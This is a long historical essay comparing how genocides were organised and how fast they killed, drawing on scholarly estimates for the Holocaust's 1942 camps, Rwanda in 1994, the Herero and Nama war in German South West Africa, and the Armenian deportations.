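Stone wanted to correct the historian Gérard Prunier's widely repeated claim that people in Rwanda died at at least five times the daily rate of the Nazi death camps. Tammes could not tell how Prunier had calculated this. Stone's own rate for Rwanda, 8,000 deaths a day, assumes 800,000 deaths in 100 days. With McDoom's estimate of about 500,000 Tutsi dead, the rate falls to 5,000 a day.

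Stone's comparison also has a weakness, because it compares the worst 100 days of the Holocaust, which lasted years, with the whole of the much shorter Rwandan genocide. Browning told Live Science that the Holocaust had the higher peak rate of killing, but that Rwanda had the higher average rate when the Holocaust is averaged over its four main years. The historian Christian Gerlach thinks the two were about equally fast. He assumes 800,000 people died in Rwanda in two months, or about 13,000 a day.

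Gerlach also doubts Stone's death toll. He told BuzzFeed News, for *The Nazis Killed 25% Of The Holocaust's Victims In Just Three Months*, that Arad's list relied too heavily on survivors' testimony. He prefers a German telegram that British codebreakers intercepted in January 1943, which points to about 1.3 million deaths. According to Scientific American's *A Biologist Reconstructs the Grotesque Efficiency of the Nazis’ Killing Machine*, the telegram counts the victims of 1942 at the three camps and a few other sites. If Stone is right that the Nazis killed 1.07 million people at the three camps in 100 days, the telegram's total leaves only about 230,000 deaths for the rest of that year, although the killing had begun at Belzec in March and at Sobibor in May. Stone's peak rate may therefore be somewhat too high, but even a rate one-fifth lower would exceed 11,000 deaths a day.

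Other specialists questioned how new the result was. Browning had written in 1992 that 75 to 80 per cent of the Holocaust's eventual victims were still alive in mid-March 1942, and that 11 months later the same share were dead. The historian Alina Bothe told The Wire that a 1996 German study had already published the death rate for the Generalgouvernement. But she found Stone's estimate of the pace plausible, given how quickly the Germans emptied the Warsaw ghetto.

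Gerlach compares the death camps with the German treatment of Soviet prisoners of war. Nearly two million of these prisoners died in German captivity in four months of 1941 and 1942, or about 16,000 a day. Most died of hunger, cold and disease in overcrowded camps. Deprivation can thus kill as quickly as the death camps did, once an army has captured the victims and fenced them in.

### Why the killing slowed

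In July 1942 Himmler ordered that hardly any Jews should remain in the Generalgouvernement by the end of the year, and Hitler demanded more speed. The rate of killing rose within days and fell sharply in November, when few Jews in the region were still alive. Germany's military setbacks did not cause the fall. ScienceAlert quotes Stone's view that the killing could have gone on at the same pace for many more months "had there been a continuous supply of victims". In Bachner's news report, *Israeli study*, Stone adds that the remaining victims were difficult to round up.

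In these months, then, the supply of victims limited the rate more than the capacity of the camps did. The peak also depended on long preparation. The Germans had spent more than two years forcing Polish Jews into ghettos, many of them near railway lines, and about five months passed between the decision to begin the operation and the first killings at Belzec. The rate of 14,700 a day leaves out all of that time and most of the people who did the work, so we cannot infer from it how quickly the same organisation could have killed a population that was still living freely.

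### The shootings of November 1943

After the revolts at Treblinka and Sobibor, Himmler feared more uprisings and ordered the murder of the Jewish forced labourers who remained in the Lublin district. On 3 and 4 November 1943, SS and police units shot more than 42,000 people, mainly at Majdanek, Poniatowa and Trawniki. The Jewish Museum in Prague's *Operations Reinhard and Erntefest* puts the force at almost 3,000 men, while the US Holocaust Memorial Museum refers to more than 2,000 shooters.

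The victims were already in camps, so nobody had to find them or bring them from distant towns. Even so, the SS assembled 3,000 men, about as many as had served in all four Einsatzgruppen in 1941. At Treblinka, a German and Trawniki staff of about 150 sometimes killed 10,000 people in a day. Shooting needed more men, but the two figures also cover different work. The 3,000 included men who only stood in cordons, as many from Battalion 101 did. The 150 did not include the police who emptied the ghettos and guarded the trains, or the prisoners, up to 1,000 of them, whom the SS forced to work in the camp.

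## Rwanda, 1994: neighbours, militias and radio

Between April and July 1994, Hutu extremists and the people they mobilised murdered around half a million members of Rwanda's Tutsi minority. The killers usually went to their victims, and often lived in the same village, whereas the Germans took more than half of their victims by train to the places where they died.

Hutu, who made up roughly nine tenths of the population, spoke the same language as Tutsi, and many families had intermarried. But Belgium, which took over Rwanda after the First World War, had registered everyone's ethnicity and reserved administrative posts for Tutsi. Hutu politicians took power at independence in 1962, and hundreds of thousands of Tutsi fled the violence of those years. In 1990 an army of exiles, the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), invaded from Uganda. President Juvénal Habyarimana, a Hutu, signed a peace agreement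 with the RPF in August 1993, but on 6 April 1994 attackers whose identity is still disputed shot down his plane.

*Mobilizing the Masses for Genocide* (Rogall, 2015) describes how, within hours, extremists from the Hutu parties seized key government posts in the capital, Kigali. That night the Presidential Guard set out to kill moderate politicians, journalists and civil rights activists. The prime minister, Agathe Uwilingiyimana, was among the first to die. The extremists had removed many of the people who could have countermanded their orders, and now controlled an administration that reached every household.

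### From the government to ten households

Rwanda's government was centralised and strictly hierarchical. The counts below come from Straus, and the averages assume a population of about 7.4 million.

| Level | Number in 1994 | Average population |
|---|---|---|
| Prefecture | 11 | 674,000 |
| Commune | 145 | 51,000 |
| Sector | about 1,510 | 4,900 |
| Cellule | about 6,300 | 1,200 |

Below the cellule, one person was responsible for each block of ten households. Verpoorten (2020), in *How Many Died in Rwanda?*, explains that these block heads reported births, deaths and moves to the head of the cellule, who reported to the sector. Each commune compiled a population report four times a year, and before the genocide its records included every individual's ethnicity. Local officials had the right to ask for identity cards, unlike census-takers from the capital.

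Orders could travel down the same chain. When the new government declared a nationwide curfew, local leaders enforced it and began to organise the killing in their own communities. Many Rwandans joined night patrols on the state's orders, and some of these patrols attacked civilians.

The German police had used the Dutch registers to find out who was Jewish and where they lived. In the Rwandan countryside, local people mostly knew already which of their neighbours were Tutsi. Written records mattered more among strangers, especially in the capital, Kigali. In January 1994 an informant reported that he had orders to register all the Tutsi in the city. He told Roméo Dallaire, the Canadian commander of the United Nations force, that he suspected the purpose was to exterminate them.

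### Roadblocks, churches and fields

Identity cards, which stated the holder's ethnicity, were most dangerous at the roadblocks that soldiers and militiamen set up across the country. The guards often did not know the travellers, and they killed anyone they took to be Tutsi, including some Hutu. The roadblocks also made it hard to flee, so many Tutsi looked for shelter nearby.

Many people went to churches, schools and government buildings in the hope of protection, so the organisers did not have to transport their victims. Attackers could surround these buildings, and Straus found that most of the large massacres took place there and that they often involved soldiers or militiamen with guns and grenades. One man armed this way could kill ten or more people in a single attack.

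Evidence from the western prefecture of Kibuye suggests how much this concentration mattered. Ibuka, a survivors' organisation, asked families across the prefecture for the names of the dead and compiled a register of almost 60,000 victims, which Verwimp (2004) used in *Death and survival during the 1994 genocide in Rwanda*. Many Tutsi from the commune of Mabanza had gone to a stadium in the prefecture's main town. Tutsi from sectors of Mabanza where few or none had gone there were more likely to survive.

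The killers also searched houses, then fields, woods and marshes. This took less weaponry but more people, preferably ones who knew the area. According to a government study whose accuracy Straus could not verify, machetes accounted for about 38 per cent of the deaths, clubs for 17 per cent and firearms for 15 per cent. The organisers could therefore recruit almost any adult man without first arming him.

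### How many died

McDoom estimates that the killers murdered 491,000 to 522,000 Tutsi, nearly two thirds of the Tutsi in Rwanda. Verpoorten raised the lower end of her range in 2020 and now puts the toll at 562,000 to 662,000.

McDoom and Verpoorten nearly agree on how many Tutsi there were before the genocide (800,000 and 812,000, respectively), but they disagree about how many survived. McDoom relies on a 2006 government census that counted 309,000 survivors. He subtracts up to 31,776 widows and widowers, who may have been Hutu, and argues that a government claiming a million Tutsi dead had little reason to exaggerate the number still alive.

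Verpoorten points out that individuals had a reason to claim to be survivors, because a state fund supported survivors. A total of 300,000 survivors would mean that 37 per cent of all Tutsi lived through the genocide, but studies of the three prefectures with the highest proportions of Tutsi estimated survival there at around 25 per cent. She therefore assumes 150,000 to 250,000 survivors. Her argument is good but not conclusive, because more than half of the Tutsi in another prefecture, Gitarama, seem to have survived.

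The most extreme claims are easier to reject. McDoom calculates that if the government's figure of about a million Tutsi dead were right, the dead and the survivors together would have made up 17.8 per cent of the population. That is slightly more than the Tutsi share in colonial times, before so many fled. Reydams (2021) adds that the government discouraged foreign help with demographic and forensic investigations and made its own counts. A much lower claim, of roughly 200,000 Tutsi dead, assumes that only 506,000 Tutsi lived in Rwanda in April 1994, but the 1991 census had counted 597,000, which was probably an undercount.

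None of these figures includes Hutu victims. The killers murdered Hutu who opposed them or refused to take part, and the RPF killed Hutu civilians as it advanced. Investigators estimated that the RPF killed between 25,000 and 45,000 people, which McDoom regards as a minimum.

### Straus's count of the attackers

Straus started from the size of the groups that carried out the attacks. Survivors had often been in hiding and could not say how many people came, so in 2002 he asked the attackers. He chose sentenced prisoners who had pleaded guilty, because they had less reason to lie than people awaiting trial. He interviewed 210 of them in 15 prisons, selecting them at random where there were enough to choose from.

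Straus asked each prisoner how many people had been in the attack and how many cellules, sectors or communes they came from. A group of 50 from two cellules counted as 25 per cellule, and a group of 300 from four sectors, with about four cellules in each, counted as 19. Of the 210 prisoners, 166 could answer both questions. The average group had 116 members, and after weighting his sample, Straus found an average of 22 attackers per cellule. Only one of the 210 said that he had attacked alone.

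Straus multiplied by 5,852 cellules rather than Rwanda's full total of about 6,300, because he left out 12 communes where he judged that no genocide had taken place. Eleven were under RPF control or in a demilitarised zone, and the twelfth, Giti, was under government control. That left 133 communes, with about 44 cellules each.

| Step | Calculation | Estimate so far |
|---|---|---|
| People in a single attack | 22 × 5,852 | 128,744 |
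| Other people who joined on other days | 30 to 35 × 5,852 | 175,560–204,820 |
| Soldiers and militiamen from outside | add 10,000 | 185,560–214,820 |
| Eleven communes with few attacks | 15 to 20 per cellule there | 178,300–207,560 |

Straus rounds the result to between 175,000 and 210,000 perpetrators. The second step, the increase from 22 to 30 or 35, is the weakest because it rests on his own judgement. He knew of no systematic way to work out how much a group's membership changed from day to day. The increase adds between 47,000 and 76,000 people, about a quarter to a third of the final figure. The averages also varied by region, from 10 attackers per cellule in Gikongoro to 38 in Butare, though he had few interviews for each prefecture.

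As a check, Straus took the 110,000 people in prison on genocide charges and subtracted 19 per cent, the rate at which courts were acquitting defendants, which left about 89,000. He then assumed that an equal number of perpetrators were dead, abroad or free, which brought him back to roughly 178,000. The check supports his estimate only if that assumption is right, and he had no count to support it.

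Even with these doubts, his estimate rules out the three million perpetrators that some Rwandan officials have claimed, which is more than the entire adult Hutu population. Between 175,000 and 210,000 people would be 14 to 17 per cent of Hutu men aged 18 to 54. Participation was on a mass scale, but more than four in five Hutu men did not join an attack.

The perpetrators also differed greatly in how many people they killed. The prisoners Straus interviewed admitted to an average of 0.7 killings each. As an illustration, he supposes that 180,000 ordinary perpetrators killed at that rate, which would account for about a quarter of 500,000 deaths. The other 20,000 perpetrators, mostly soldiers, militiamen and unusually zealous civilians, would then have killed nearly 19 people each. The prisoners may have understated their own crimes, but the sample under-represents the worst killers, many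 of whom were dead, in exile or awaiting an international trial.

### What the local courts recorded

After 2001 the government set up about 10,000 local courts, called gacaca, where communities tried people accused of taking part in the genocide. In *Analyzing Participation in the 1994 Genocide in Rwanda*, Nyseth Nzitatira, Edgerton and Frizzell (2023) matched the records of about 1.6 million trials to count individuals instead of cases. They estimate that the courts found between 229,069 and 234,155 people guilty of a violent offence. Their total, which includes people guilty only of property crimes such as looting, is between 847,233 and 888,307.

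The number of people guilty of violence is only slightly above Straus's range, though the two estimates rest on very different evidence. They are comparable because neither includes people who only looted. Both could still be wrong. The courts convicted some innocent people and missed many of the guilty, and Nyseth Nzitatira and colleagues acknowledge flaws in the data.

Other scholars give much higher numbers for violence alone. Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, uses gacaca data on about 509,000 prosecutions. His figure counts accusations, so it includes people whom the courts later acquitted and may count some people more than once. Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, notes that each court tried crimes committed in its own area, so a man who attacked in several places could appear in several courts' records. Nyseth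 Nzitatira and colleagues cite a later estimate of 423,000 by McDoom, and attribute the high figures partly to less complete and less precise court data.

Taking 500,000 Tutsi dead, the different counts give very different ratios:

| Who is counted | Number | Victims per person counted |
|---|---|---|
| Joined an attack (Straus) | 175,000–210,000 | 2.4–2.9 |
| Found guilty of violence | 229,069–234,155 | 2.1–2.2 |
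| Took part in violence (McDoom's later estimate) | 423,000 | 1.2 |
| Prosecuted for violence | about 509,000 | 1.0 |
| Found guilty of any offence | 847,233–888,307 | 0.6 |

If looters count as participants, the Rwandan genocide had more participants than victims. The participants had a median age of 34, and nearly 90 per cent were men. That age does not fit the common picture of a genocide carried out mainly by gangs of youths, although such gangs could still have done much of the killing. Among those guilty of violence, 11 per cent committed a quarter of the crimes.

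### What the soldiers and militiamen added

After Habyarimana's death, the government had about 50,000 soldiers and militiamen it could send around the country. At first they were mostly in Kigali and other large towns. The best-known militia, the Interahamwe, belonged to the president's party and had recruited many unemployed young men. Rogall asked whether these outsiders caused civilians to join the killing or whether the civilians would have killed anyway.

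Comparing places with many outside militiamen to places with few could overstate or understate the militiamen's influence on civilians. It would overstate their influence if a forceful local leader had encouraged both militia and civilian violence, and understate it if the organisers had sent their men to places where civilians were reluctant.

Rogall dealt with this problem by using rainfall. Rwanda had few good main roads in 1994, and vehicles could reach most villages only by dirt tracks. Heavy rain slowed them down more when a village was far from a main road. He therefore combined each village's distance from the road with the rain that fell along the way during the genocide. He allowed for the distance itself, the rain in the village and the usual rainfall at that time of year. The remaining differences came from the unusual weather of 1994, which should have affected the killing only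 by making it harder for armed men to arrive. The "villages" in his study are sectors. He measured participation by the number of people prosecuted in the gacaca courts.

He found that each additional militiaman from outside led about 7.3 more civilians to take part and, if the effect was the same at every level, caused 13 more deaths. A 1 per cent increase in militiamen raised civilian participation by about 1.3 per cent, twice as much as a simple comparison of villages suggests. The gap could have arisen because the organisers sent their men where they expected the most reluctance, or because of errors in the data.

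If 50,000 outsiders each drew in 7.3 civilians, they brought roughly 365,000 people into the genocide. Including the outsiders, that makes 415,000, a little over four fifths of everyone prosecuted for violence. Rogall puts the share at 83 per cent and regards that as a minimum for their share of the deaths too, since the outsiders probably killed more people each than civilians did. *Mobilizing the masses to murder* (2021), the American Economic Association's summary of the published version, also holds these men, about a tenth of the perpetrators, ultimately responsible for over 80 per cent of the Tutsi deaths.

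The 80 per cent includes people killed by civilians who, by Rogall's estimate, would not have taken part if the outsiders had not come, so the 50,000 men did not personally kill that share of the victims. Straus's illustration, in which a tenth of the perpetrators did three quarters of the killing, counts only the people they killed themselves.

Rogall's percentage also involves a large extrapolation. Rain kept some militiamen away from some villages while the genocide went on elsewhere, and we cannot be sure what would have happened if no militiamen had gone to any village. Local police and officials might have organised attacks without them. People who delayed or prevented killing in one place might also have acted more boldly if the whole campaign had been faltering.

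The result bears on whether outsiders could have stopped the genocide. Dallaire insisted that he could have prevented it with 5,000 to 8,000 well-equipped troops. Critics reply that no force could have reached every part of the country in time. Rogall argues that a force would not have needed to, because most of the armed men started out in the towns and had to travel by road. A few thousand soldiers might have held the main roads out of Kigali, even though they could not have guarded 6,300 cellules.

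### Saturdays before the genocide

Another study, *Preparing for Genocide* by Bonnier, Poulsen and colleagues, examines village meetings in the years before 1994. Every Saturday, villagers had to meet for umuganda, compulsory work on roads and other community projects, and the authorities regularly used these meetings for political propaganda. The researchers reasoned that rain would disrupt the meetings, and found that each additional rainy Saturday reduced civilian participation in the genocide by 5 per cent.

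The meetings seem to have helped prepare people to take part. Villagers may have come to believe the propaganda, or become used to turning out with their neighbours whenever a local official called them, or both. Rain would have interfered with both processes, so the two are hard to separate in this study. The second explanation fits well with Straus's evidence that people attacked in groups, and with how quickly local leaders assembled those groups in April.

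### How much the radio contributed

Hutu hardliners founded Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM) in 1993. It mixed popular music and gossip with hostility to Tutsi, and quickly became the country's most popular station. Once the genocide began, its broadcasters called for the killing of Tutsi and sometimes named individuals or said where they were. An international court later convicted its founders of instigating genocide.

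Yanagizawa-Drott tried to measure how many people RTLM drew into the violence. The station had two transmitters, one on a mountain in the north-west and one in Kigali, and Rwanda's hills can block the signal. He used engineering software and a detailed terrain map to predict which parts of each village could receive the broadcasts. He then compared villages within the same commune, allowing for their altitude and their distance from the transmitter. After these adjustments, whether a hill blocked the signal should have affected the violence only by determining who could hear the station.

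Villages with full RTLM coverage had 62 to 69 per cent more people prosecuted for violence than villages with none. But few villages were at either extreme, and a more typical difference in reception raised the number by 12 or 13 per cent. Reception of Radio Rwanda, the less extreme government station, had no detectable effect, which suggests that the content of RTLM's programmes mattered rather than access to a radio signal alone.

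Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 participants nationwide to RTLM, or some 10 per cent of those prosecuted. About 22,000 of these were militia members and others whom the courts classed as organisers or leaders. He estimates that 6,000 of these 22,000 took part because their own village had reception and the other 16,000 because nearby villages did. He found no such effect of nearby reception among ordinary civilians. One explanation is that the broadcasts persuaded a small number of local leaders, who then recruited others in person. RTLM's share of deaths could be higher than its 10 per cent share of participants, since militia members were usually better armed.

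Straus had already doubted that the radio was a major cause. In a later article, which Danning summarises, he reported that most of his 210 interviewees had joined after local people approached them, and that the most extreme broadcasts came after most of the killing. He did find some signs of an effect, mainly on the most committed killers. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and violence in the Rwandan genocide II*, a blog post about an early version of Yanagizawa-Drott's paper, points out that the two positions are compatible. Straus mainly claims that such broadcasts matter only amid wider violence, and an estimate of their average effect cannot disprove that.

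Danning objects that reception is a poor guide to listening. Yanagizawa-Drott estimates that only about a fifth of the population could receive RTLM, yet a third of households owned a radio. Researchers have found that people in Zambia and Kenya carry radios to work in the fields, and many fields in Rwanda are on hillsides, where reception is better. Some Rwandans listened in bars or at a neighbour's house. One militia member spent his mornings on the roof of his shop listening to the radio, then climbed down and told people what he had heard. If such habits were common, what people heard varied less between villages than reception estimates based on terrain suggest.

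Danning also tested whether reception helped to predict violence. He repeatedly fitted Yanagizawa-Drott's model to three quarters of the villages and used it to predict prosecutions in the rest. The model correctly ranked which of two villages had more prosecutions 64.4 per cent of the time, and 64.5 per cent of the time when he left out radio reception.

This should lower our confidence in the figure of 51,000, but it does not show that the radio had no effect. A modest cause can add almost nothing to a prediction when many larger influences are at work. If people in villages without reception also heard the broadcasts, a comparison between villages would tend to understate the radio's effect. The more serious possibility is that the hills influenced both reception and violence in a way the model does not account for. The lack of any effect from Radio Rwanda counts somewhat against that,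 because hills would interfere with its signal too.

Danning also cites the sociologist Hollie Nyseth Brehm, who compared whole communes and found no significant link between RTLM coverage and the level of killing, although she had earlier found that killing began sooner where coverage was greater. Comparing whole communes discards the local differences that Yanagizawa-Drott's method depends on, so her result does not refute his. But even if his estimate is correct, about 90 per cent of those prosecuted would have taken part without RTLM.

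### Authority, persuasion and coercion

There is stronger evidence that personal contact with someone in authority caused violence. In the southern commune of Maraba, the killing began nearly two weeks after Habyarimana's death, the day after the new president visited. Within four days, most of the local Tutsi were dead. Radio reception was poor there, so the case is weak evidence about RTLM's effect. Rogall likewise found that militiamen had to be physically present in a village to mobilise its people, and that radio propaganda could not make up for their absence.

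Authority alone may not explain who joined. Danning describes McDoom's study of one sector, where participants tended to live near other participants or in the same household. McDoom concluded that pressure from neighbours and relatives was the main influence, and found only tentative evidence of pressure from above. The two kinds of pressure could work together. An official or militia leader might start a group, and each person who joined would make it harder for the next to stay at home.

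Rogall also examined whether the militias had to force civilians to take part. He had no direct records of threats, so he worked out what pattern of participation to expect if villagers resisted and if they followed the militiamen's example and orders. Most villages fitted the second pattern. In about 9 per cent, where marriages between Hutu and Tutsi were common, force seems to have been necessary. According to the AEA summary, the militias were so outnumbered that villagers who resisted together would probably have overwhelmed them.

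The threats were nevertheless real. RTLM's broadcasters warned that anyone who refused to kill was an accomplice of the enemy, and soldiers and militiamen killed thousands of Hutu who opposed them. In a survey that McDoom cites, 43 of 1,620 Hutu in three prefectures died violently. Hutu militias killed nine and government soldiers one, together about 0.6 per cent of the sample, while the RPF killed 21. A few public killings may frighten a whole village, and the survey does not count beatings or fines. Still, the 0.6 per cent figure makes it unlikely that hundreds of thousands of people took part mainly because they faced death if they refused.

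Many people also had something to gain. More than 600,000 were guilty only of property crimes, and the government had made it clear that nobody would punish them for taking Tutsi property. One perpetrator told an interviewer that killing paid better than farming a poor plot.

Most Hutu men never joined an attack, but very few tried to stop one. Straus argues in later work that leaders of a genocide need only this compliance from most of the population. The political scientists John Mueller and Benjamin Valentino have made related arguments about mass killing in general. In Rwanda the compliance lasted until the RPF defeated the army and the militias in July, by which time most of the country's Tutsi were dead.

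## The Herero and the Armenians: death by expulsion

Soldiers and police in German South West Africa (now Namibia) and the Ottoman Empire did much of their killing by driving people from their homes into dry country, where many died of thirst, hunger, exposure and disease. The organisers of the Rwandan genocide needed a very large number of attackers because most of the killing happened at close range. One might expect a government that relies on thirst and hunger to need far fewer people.

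### Getting an army to the Herero

The Herero were cattle herders in the centre of the German colony. Settlers had been taking their land and water, and often whipped African workers. On 12 January 1904 the Herero rebelled and killed about 150 settlers. The colony's 766 soldiers could not put down the revolt, so Germany sent another 14,000, according to German History in Documents and Images. The Nama, a people further south, joined the war that October. The Herero numbered only 60,000 to 80,000 and the Nama about 20,000, so Germany sent roughly one soldier for every five to seven of them.

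Kalb's *Access and Destruction* shows in detail how hard it was to supply these troops. Supplies for the centre of the colony came through the small port of Swakopmund and went inland to Windhoek on a narrow-gauge railway. Herero fighters tore up the track, and flash floods washed away bridges. The floods also carried sand into the sea, and currents swept it against the pier. By September ships could use the pier for only four or five hours a day, instead of twelve to fourteen. Crews landed cargo on rafts and pushed horses and oxen into the surf to swim ashore. In November the chancellor asked parliament for 2.2 million marks as a first payment towards repairing the harbour.

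Beyond the railway, everything went by ox-wagon. One driver took two months to reach the fighting and often had to stop for four or five days to rest his oxen. Typhoid spread among the soldiers, and by one estimate illness killed 725 of them during the war.

The soldiers also relied on many other people. Between 500 and 600 Kru seamen from West Africa worked in the harbour in 1904. Drivers came from the Cape Colony, and Damara auxiliaries helped to find water. Häussler recounts that the Witbooi, a Nama group, fought for the Germans until they changed sides in October. Even some Herero stayed with the German forces after the revolt began. Dierks notes in *The Colonial Period* that the army had long employed Herero as drivers, herdsmen, labourers and soldiers.

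### Into the Omaheke

By the summer most of the Herero had gathered with their cattle at the Waterberg, a plateau with good water beside the Omaheke, a dry region of deep sand. They expected peace talks, and the governor, Theodor Leutwein, was willing to hold them. But the government in Berlin gave the command to General Lothar von Trotha, who was unwilling to negotiate. He attacked on 11 August with about 4,000 men and tried to surround the Herero, but tens of thousands broke out and fled into the Omaheke.

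Small groups of Herero had often crossed this country, moving with the seasons from one waterhole to the next. But the waterholes could not supply thousands of people and their herds at once in the hottest part of the year. German patrols followed the Herero and kept them from turning back. The patrols had bases outside the desert, but they also ran short of water. They found holes that people had dug in the sand without reaching water. By the end of September the troops were too exhausted to go on. Trotha then closed off the western edge of the desert with a line of posts about 250 kilometres long.

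On 2 October 1904, Lothar von Trotha issued a proclamation to the Herero, reproduced in full in German History in Documents and Images' *Lothar von Trotha’s Extermination Order (October 2, 1904)*. He ordered them to leave the colony and said his troops would shoot any who stayed, "with or without a gun, with or without cattle". He offered 1,000 marks for each captured chief and 5,000 for Samuel Maharero, the paramount chief. In an addition for his troops, he told them to fire over the heads of women and children, who would "run away if one shoots at them twice". He expected the troops to take no more male prisoners.

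The order still drove women and children back into the desert, but the addition meant that a soldier could help to kill a family without shooting at them, and that one post could turn back many families in a day.

Alfred von Schlieffen, the army's chief of staff in Berlin, sympathised with Trotha's aim but told the chancellor that Trotha lacked the means to achieve it. The troops could hold the edge of the Omaheke but could not force out the people still inside. The order had also caused an outcry in Germany, and Kaiser Wilhelm II withdrew it in December.

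### Military habit or the general's intent

Isabel Hull argues in *Absolute Destruction* (2005) that the army arrived at extermination largely through its ordinary practices. German officers aimed to destroy an enemy's forces completely, took great risks with their own supplies, and saw a negotiated peace as a failure. When the encirclement at the Waterberg failed, they pursued the Herero, as they had been trained to do. They had barely enough food and water for themselves and made no provision for prisoners, so the pursuit became mass killing. The civilian authorities had too little control over the army to stop the killing quickly. In Hull's view, Trotha's proclamation put into words what his troops had been doing for weeks, and Kalb agrees that it codified existing behaviour.

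Other historians think Trotha meant to destroy the Herero almost from the beginning, and they put more weight on his racial ideas. Ludwig von Estorff, who led one of the pursuing units, suggested accepting the Herero's surrender, and wrote later that Trotha refused because he wanted to exterminate them. A few authors deny that the order existed or had much effect. Jan-Bart Gewald answers them in *The great General of the Kaiser* by pointing out that the authentic text is in the Botswana National Archives.

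Hull's explanation hardly excuses German policy, though her critics sometimes treat it as if it did. Bolaños (2022), in *Wo ist heute das Volk der Herero*, counts her among the historians who trace a line from imperial Germany to the Nazis, because she thinks an exceptionally violent military culture connected the two. Her account explains well why an army that could barely supply itself kept going, but less well why Trotha rejected Estorff's proposal, which would have been easier to carry out. On either view, the army needed no register of the Herero and no long preparation. It began driving them to their deaths within days of a battle that had gone wrong.

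### The camps and the death toll

After the Kaiser withdrew the order, the Germans stopped keeping the Herero out and began bringing them in. Missionaries set up collection points, and starving people came in on their own, so the army did not have to search for them. The authorities then sent the survivors to concentration camps and put them to work on the railways and in the harbours. In Swakopmund, teams of eight women pulled wagons in place of oxen. The prisoners lived in shelters of sacking in the cold coastal fog, with little food, and many caught pneumonia.

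By Kalb's figures, 7,682 of about 17,000 prisoners, or 45 per cent, died between October 1904 and March 1907. Some 15,000 of the prisoners were Herero and 2,000 were Nama. The Nama had fought a guerrilla war in the south, which tied down thousands of German troops long after the Herero's defeat. In September 1906 the army began moving Nama prisoners to Shark Island, off the port of Lüderitz. By the following April, 1,032 of 1,795 prisoners there had died. Estorff, who by then commanded the troops in the colony, had the survivors moved to the mainland.

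Nobody had counted the Herero before the war, so published estimates of the dead range from 24,000 to 100,000. A German census in 1911 found 15,130 Herero in the colony, and about 2,000 had escaped to British territory. If there were 60,000 to 80,000 before the war, 43,000 to 63,000 died, or 72 to 79 per cent. The calculation ignores births and people whom the census missed, but it shows that the proportion who died is less uncertain than the number. About 10,000 Nama, roughly half the population, also died.

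On these figures, the camps account for no more than about 15 per cent of the deaths. Most of the other victims died earlier, in the fighting, during the pursuit or in the desert.

### Disarming the Armenians

The Ottoman government began with much more control over its victims. Armenians were a Christian minority spread across the empire, and they already paid its taxes and served in its army. Before the First World War they numbered about 1.2 million by Ottoman statistics and 1.9 million by the Armenian church's count. Estimates of how many died from 1915 onwards range from 600,000 to 1.5 million, and many historians think it was around a million. Turkey still denies that this was genocide.

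The Ottoman Empire, governed by a nationalist party called the Committee of Union and Progress, entered the war on Germany's side in late 1914. It called up men aged 18 to 45, including 60,000 Armenians, according to the Armenian Genocide Museum-Institute. In January 1915 the war minister, Enver Pasha, lost a disastrous battle against the Russians at Sarikamish. Enver wrote to the Armenian patriarch to thank the Armenian soldiers, some of whom had saved him from capture. But the defeat soon became a pretext for accusing Armenians of treachery. In late February Enver ordered commanders to disarm their Armenian soldiers, and the army moved them into labour battalions, which built roads and carried supplies.

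Enver claimed that the transfer would stop Armenians from defecting to the Russians. 1914-1918-online's *Labour Battalions (Ottoman Empire/Middle East)* rejects this explanation and argues that the transfer was meant to leave the soldiers defenceless and deprive their villages of protectors. The motive in February is hard to prove, but the transfer left the men most able to fight disarmed and working under guard, often far from home. They had reported for duty as the law required, so the state had found and isolated them largely through ordinary conscription.

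Guards began to murder some of these men by March. They usually took the men away in small groups, and killing a small group of unarmed men required few people at a time. ANI Armenian Research Center's *The Army's Role in the Eradication of the Armenians* distinguishes two groups of victims. From late February onwards, soldiers killed Armenians from the provinces of Erzerum and Bitlis who were still in combat units. The decision to kill the labour battalions in the area of the Third Army, on the Russian front, came around 15 May, about when the decision was made to deport the civilians.

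*Labor Battalions in the First World War*, a Turkish account from Marmara University, acknowledges hunger, epidemics and deaths in the battalions but claims there is no evidence of massacres. This disregards the testimony of survivors and the reports of foreign diplomats. Some Armenian soldiers survived. The army and the railway builders needed labour, and an order in the summer of 1915, months after the deportations began, exempted soldiers and their families from deportation.

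In a few places Armenians still had weapons and men to use them. In the city of Van they held their quarter for about a month in the spring of 1915, until Russian troops arrived. Around 4,000 villagers held out on Musa Dagh, a mountain on the Mediterranean coast, until French warships rescued them in September. Both groups needed a foreign army or navy nearby, but they also show the kind of resistance that disarming Armenian soldiers prevented elsewhere.

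### Orders, escorts and killing squads

On 24 April 1915 the police in Constantinople began arresting Armenian politicians, writers and clergy, more than 200 of them on the first night. Officials in the provinces did the same. Most of the prisoners were later killed, so communities facing deportation lost the people who might have organised a response or alerted foreign governments.

A law of 27 May let army commanders deport whole communities on suspicion of treason or for military reasons. Talaat Pasha, the interior minister, telegraphed the orders to provincial governors. In *The Young Turks' Crime Against Humanity* (2012), the historian Taner Akçam argues that instructions travelled by two routes. The ministry sent telegrams about deportation, some telling officials to protect and feed the deportees, while party representatives brought separate, secret instructions to kill them. If he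 is right, thousands of clerks and policemen could do their part without receiving an order to kill.

In *The Armenians and Ottoman Military Policy, 1915*, Erickson (2008) instead sees the deportations as a response to Armenian insurgents who threatened the army's supply lines in the east. Some Armenians did fight the Ottoman army, and a government at war might have moved people away from a vulnerable road. But the threat to supply lines cannot explain why the government also deported Armenians from western towns hundreds of miles from the front, or why guards killed disarmed Armenian soldiers.

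Raymond Kévorkian reconstructs the deportation routes in *The Armenian Genocide* (2011). In the eastern provinces, armed men usually killed most of the adult men near their homes, and the women, children and old people then walked south. In the west, families more often left together, and many travelled part of the way on the unfinished Berlin–Baghdad railway. Most routes met in northern Syria. Kévorkian counts about 300 convoys with roughly a million people, an average of more than 3,000 per convoy.

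The deportation convoys had small escorts. In *The Armenian Genocide, 1915*, Üngör quotes Shahen Derderian, a survivor from Sivas, who remembered mounted policemen riding at each end of the caravan while Turkish neighbours watched from their windows. Henry Morgenthau, the American ambassador, described in his 1918 memoir a convoy of 3,000 people that left Harput with 70 gendarmes, or rural police. At that ratio, a million deportees would have needed about 23,000 escorts if everyone had marched at once, but the convoys left over several months, so the same men could escort more than one. Morgenthau's book was wartime propaganda, and one convoy may not be typical, but a small escort fits what Derderian remembered.

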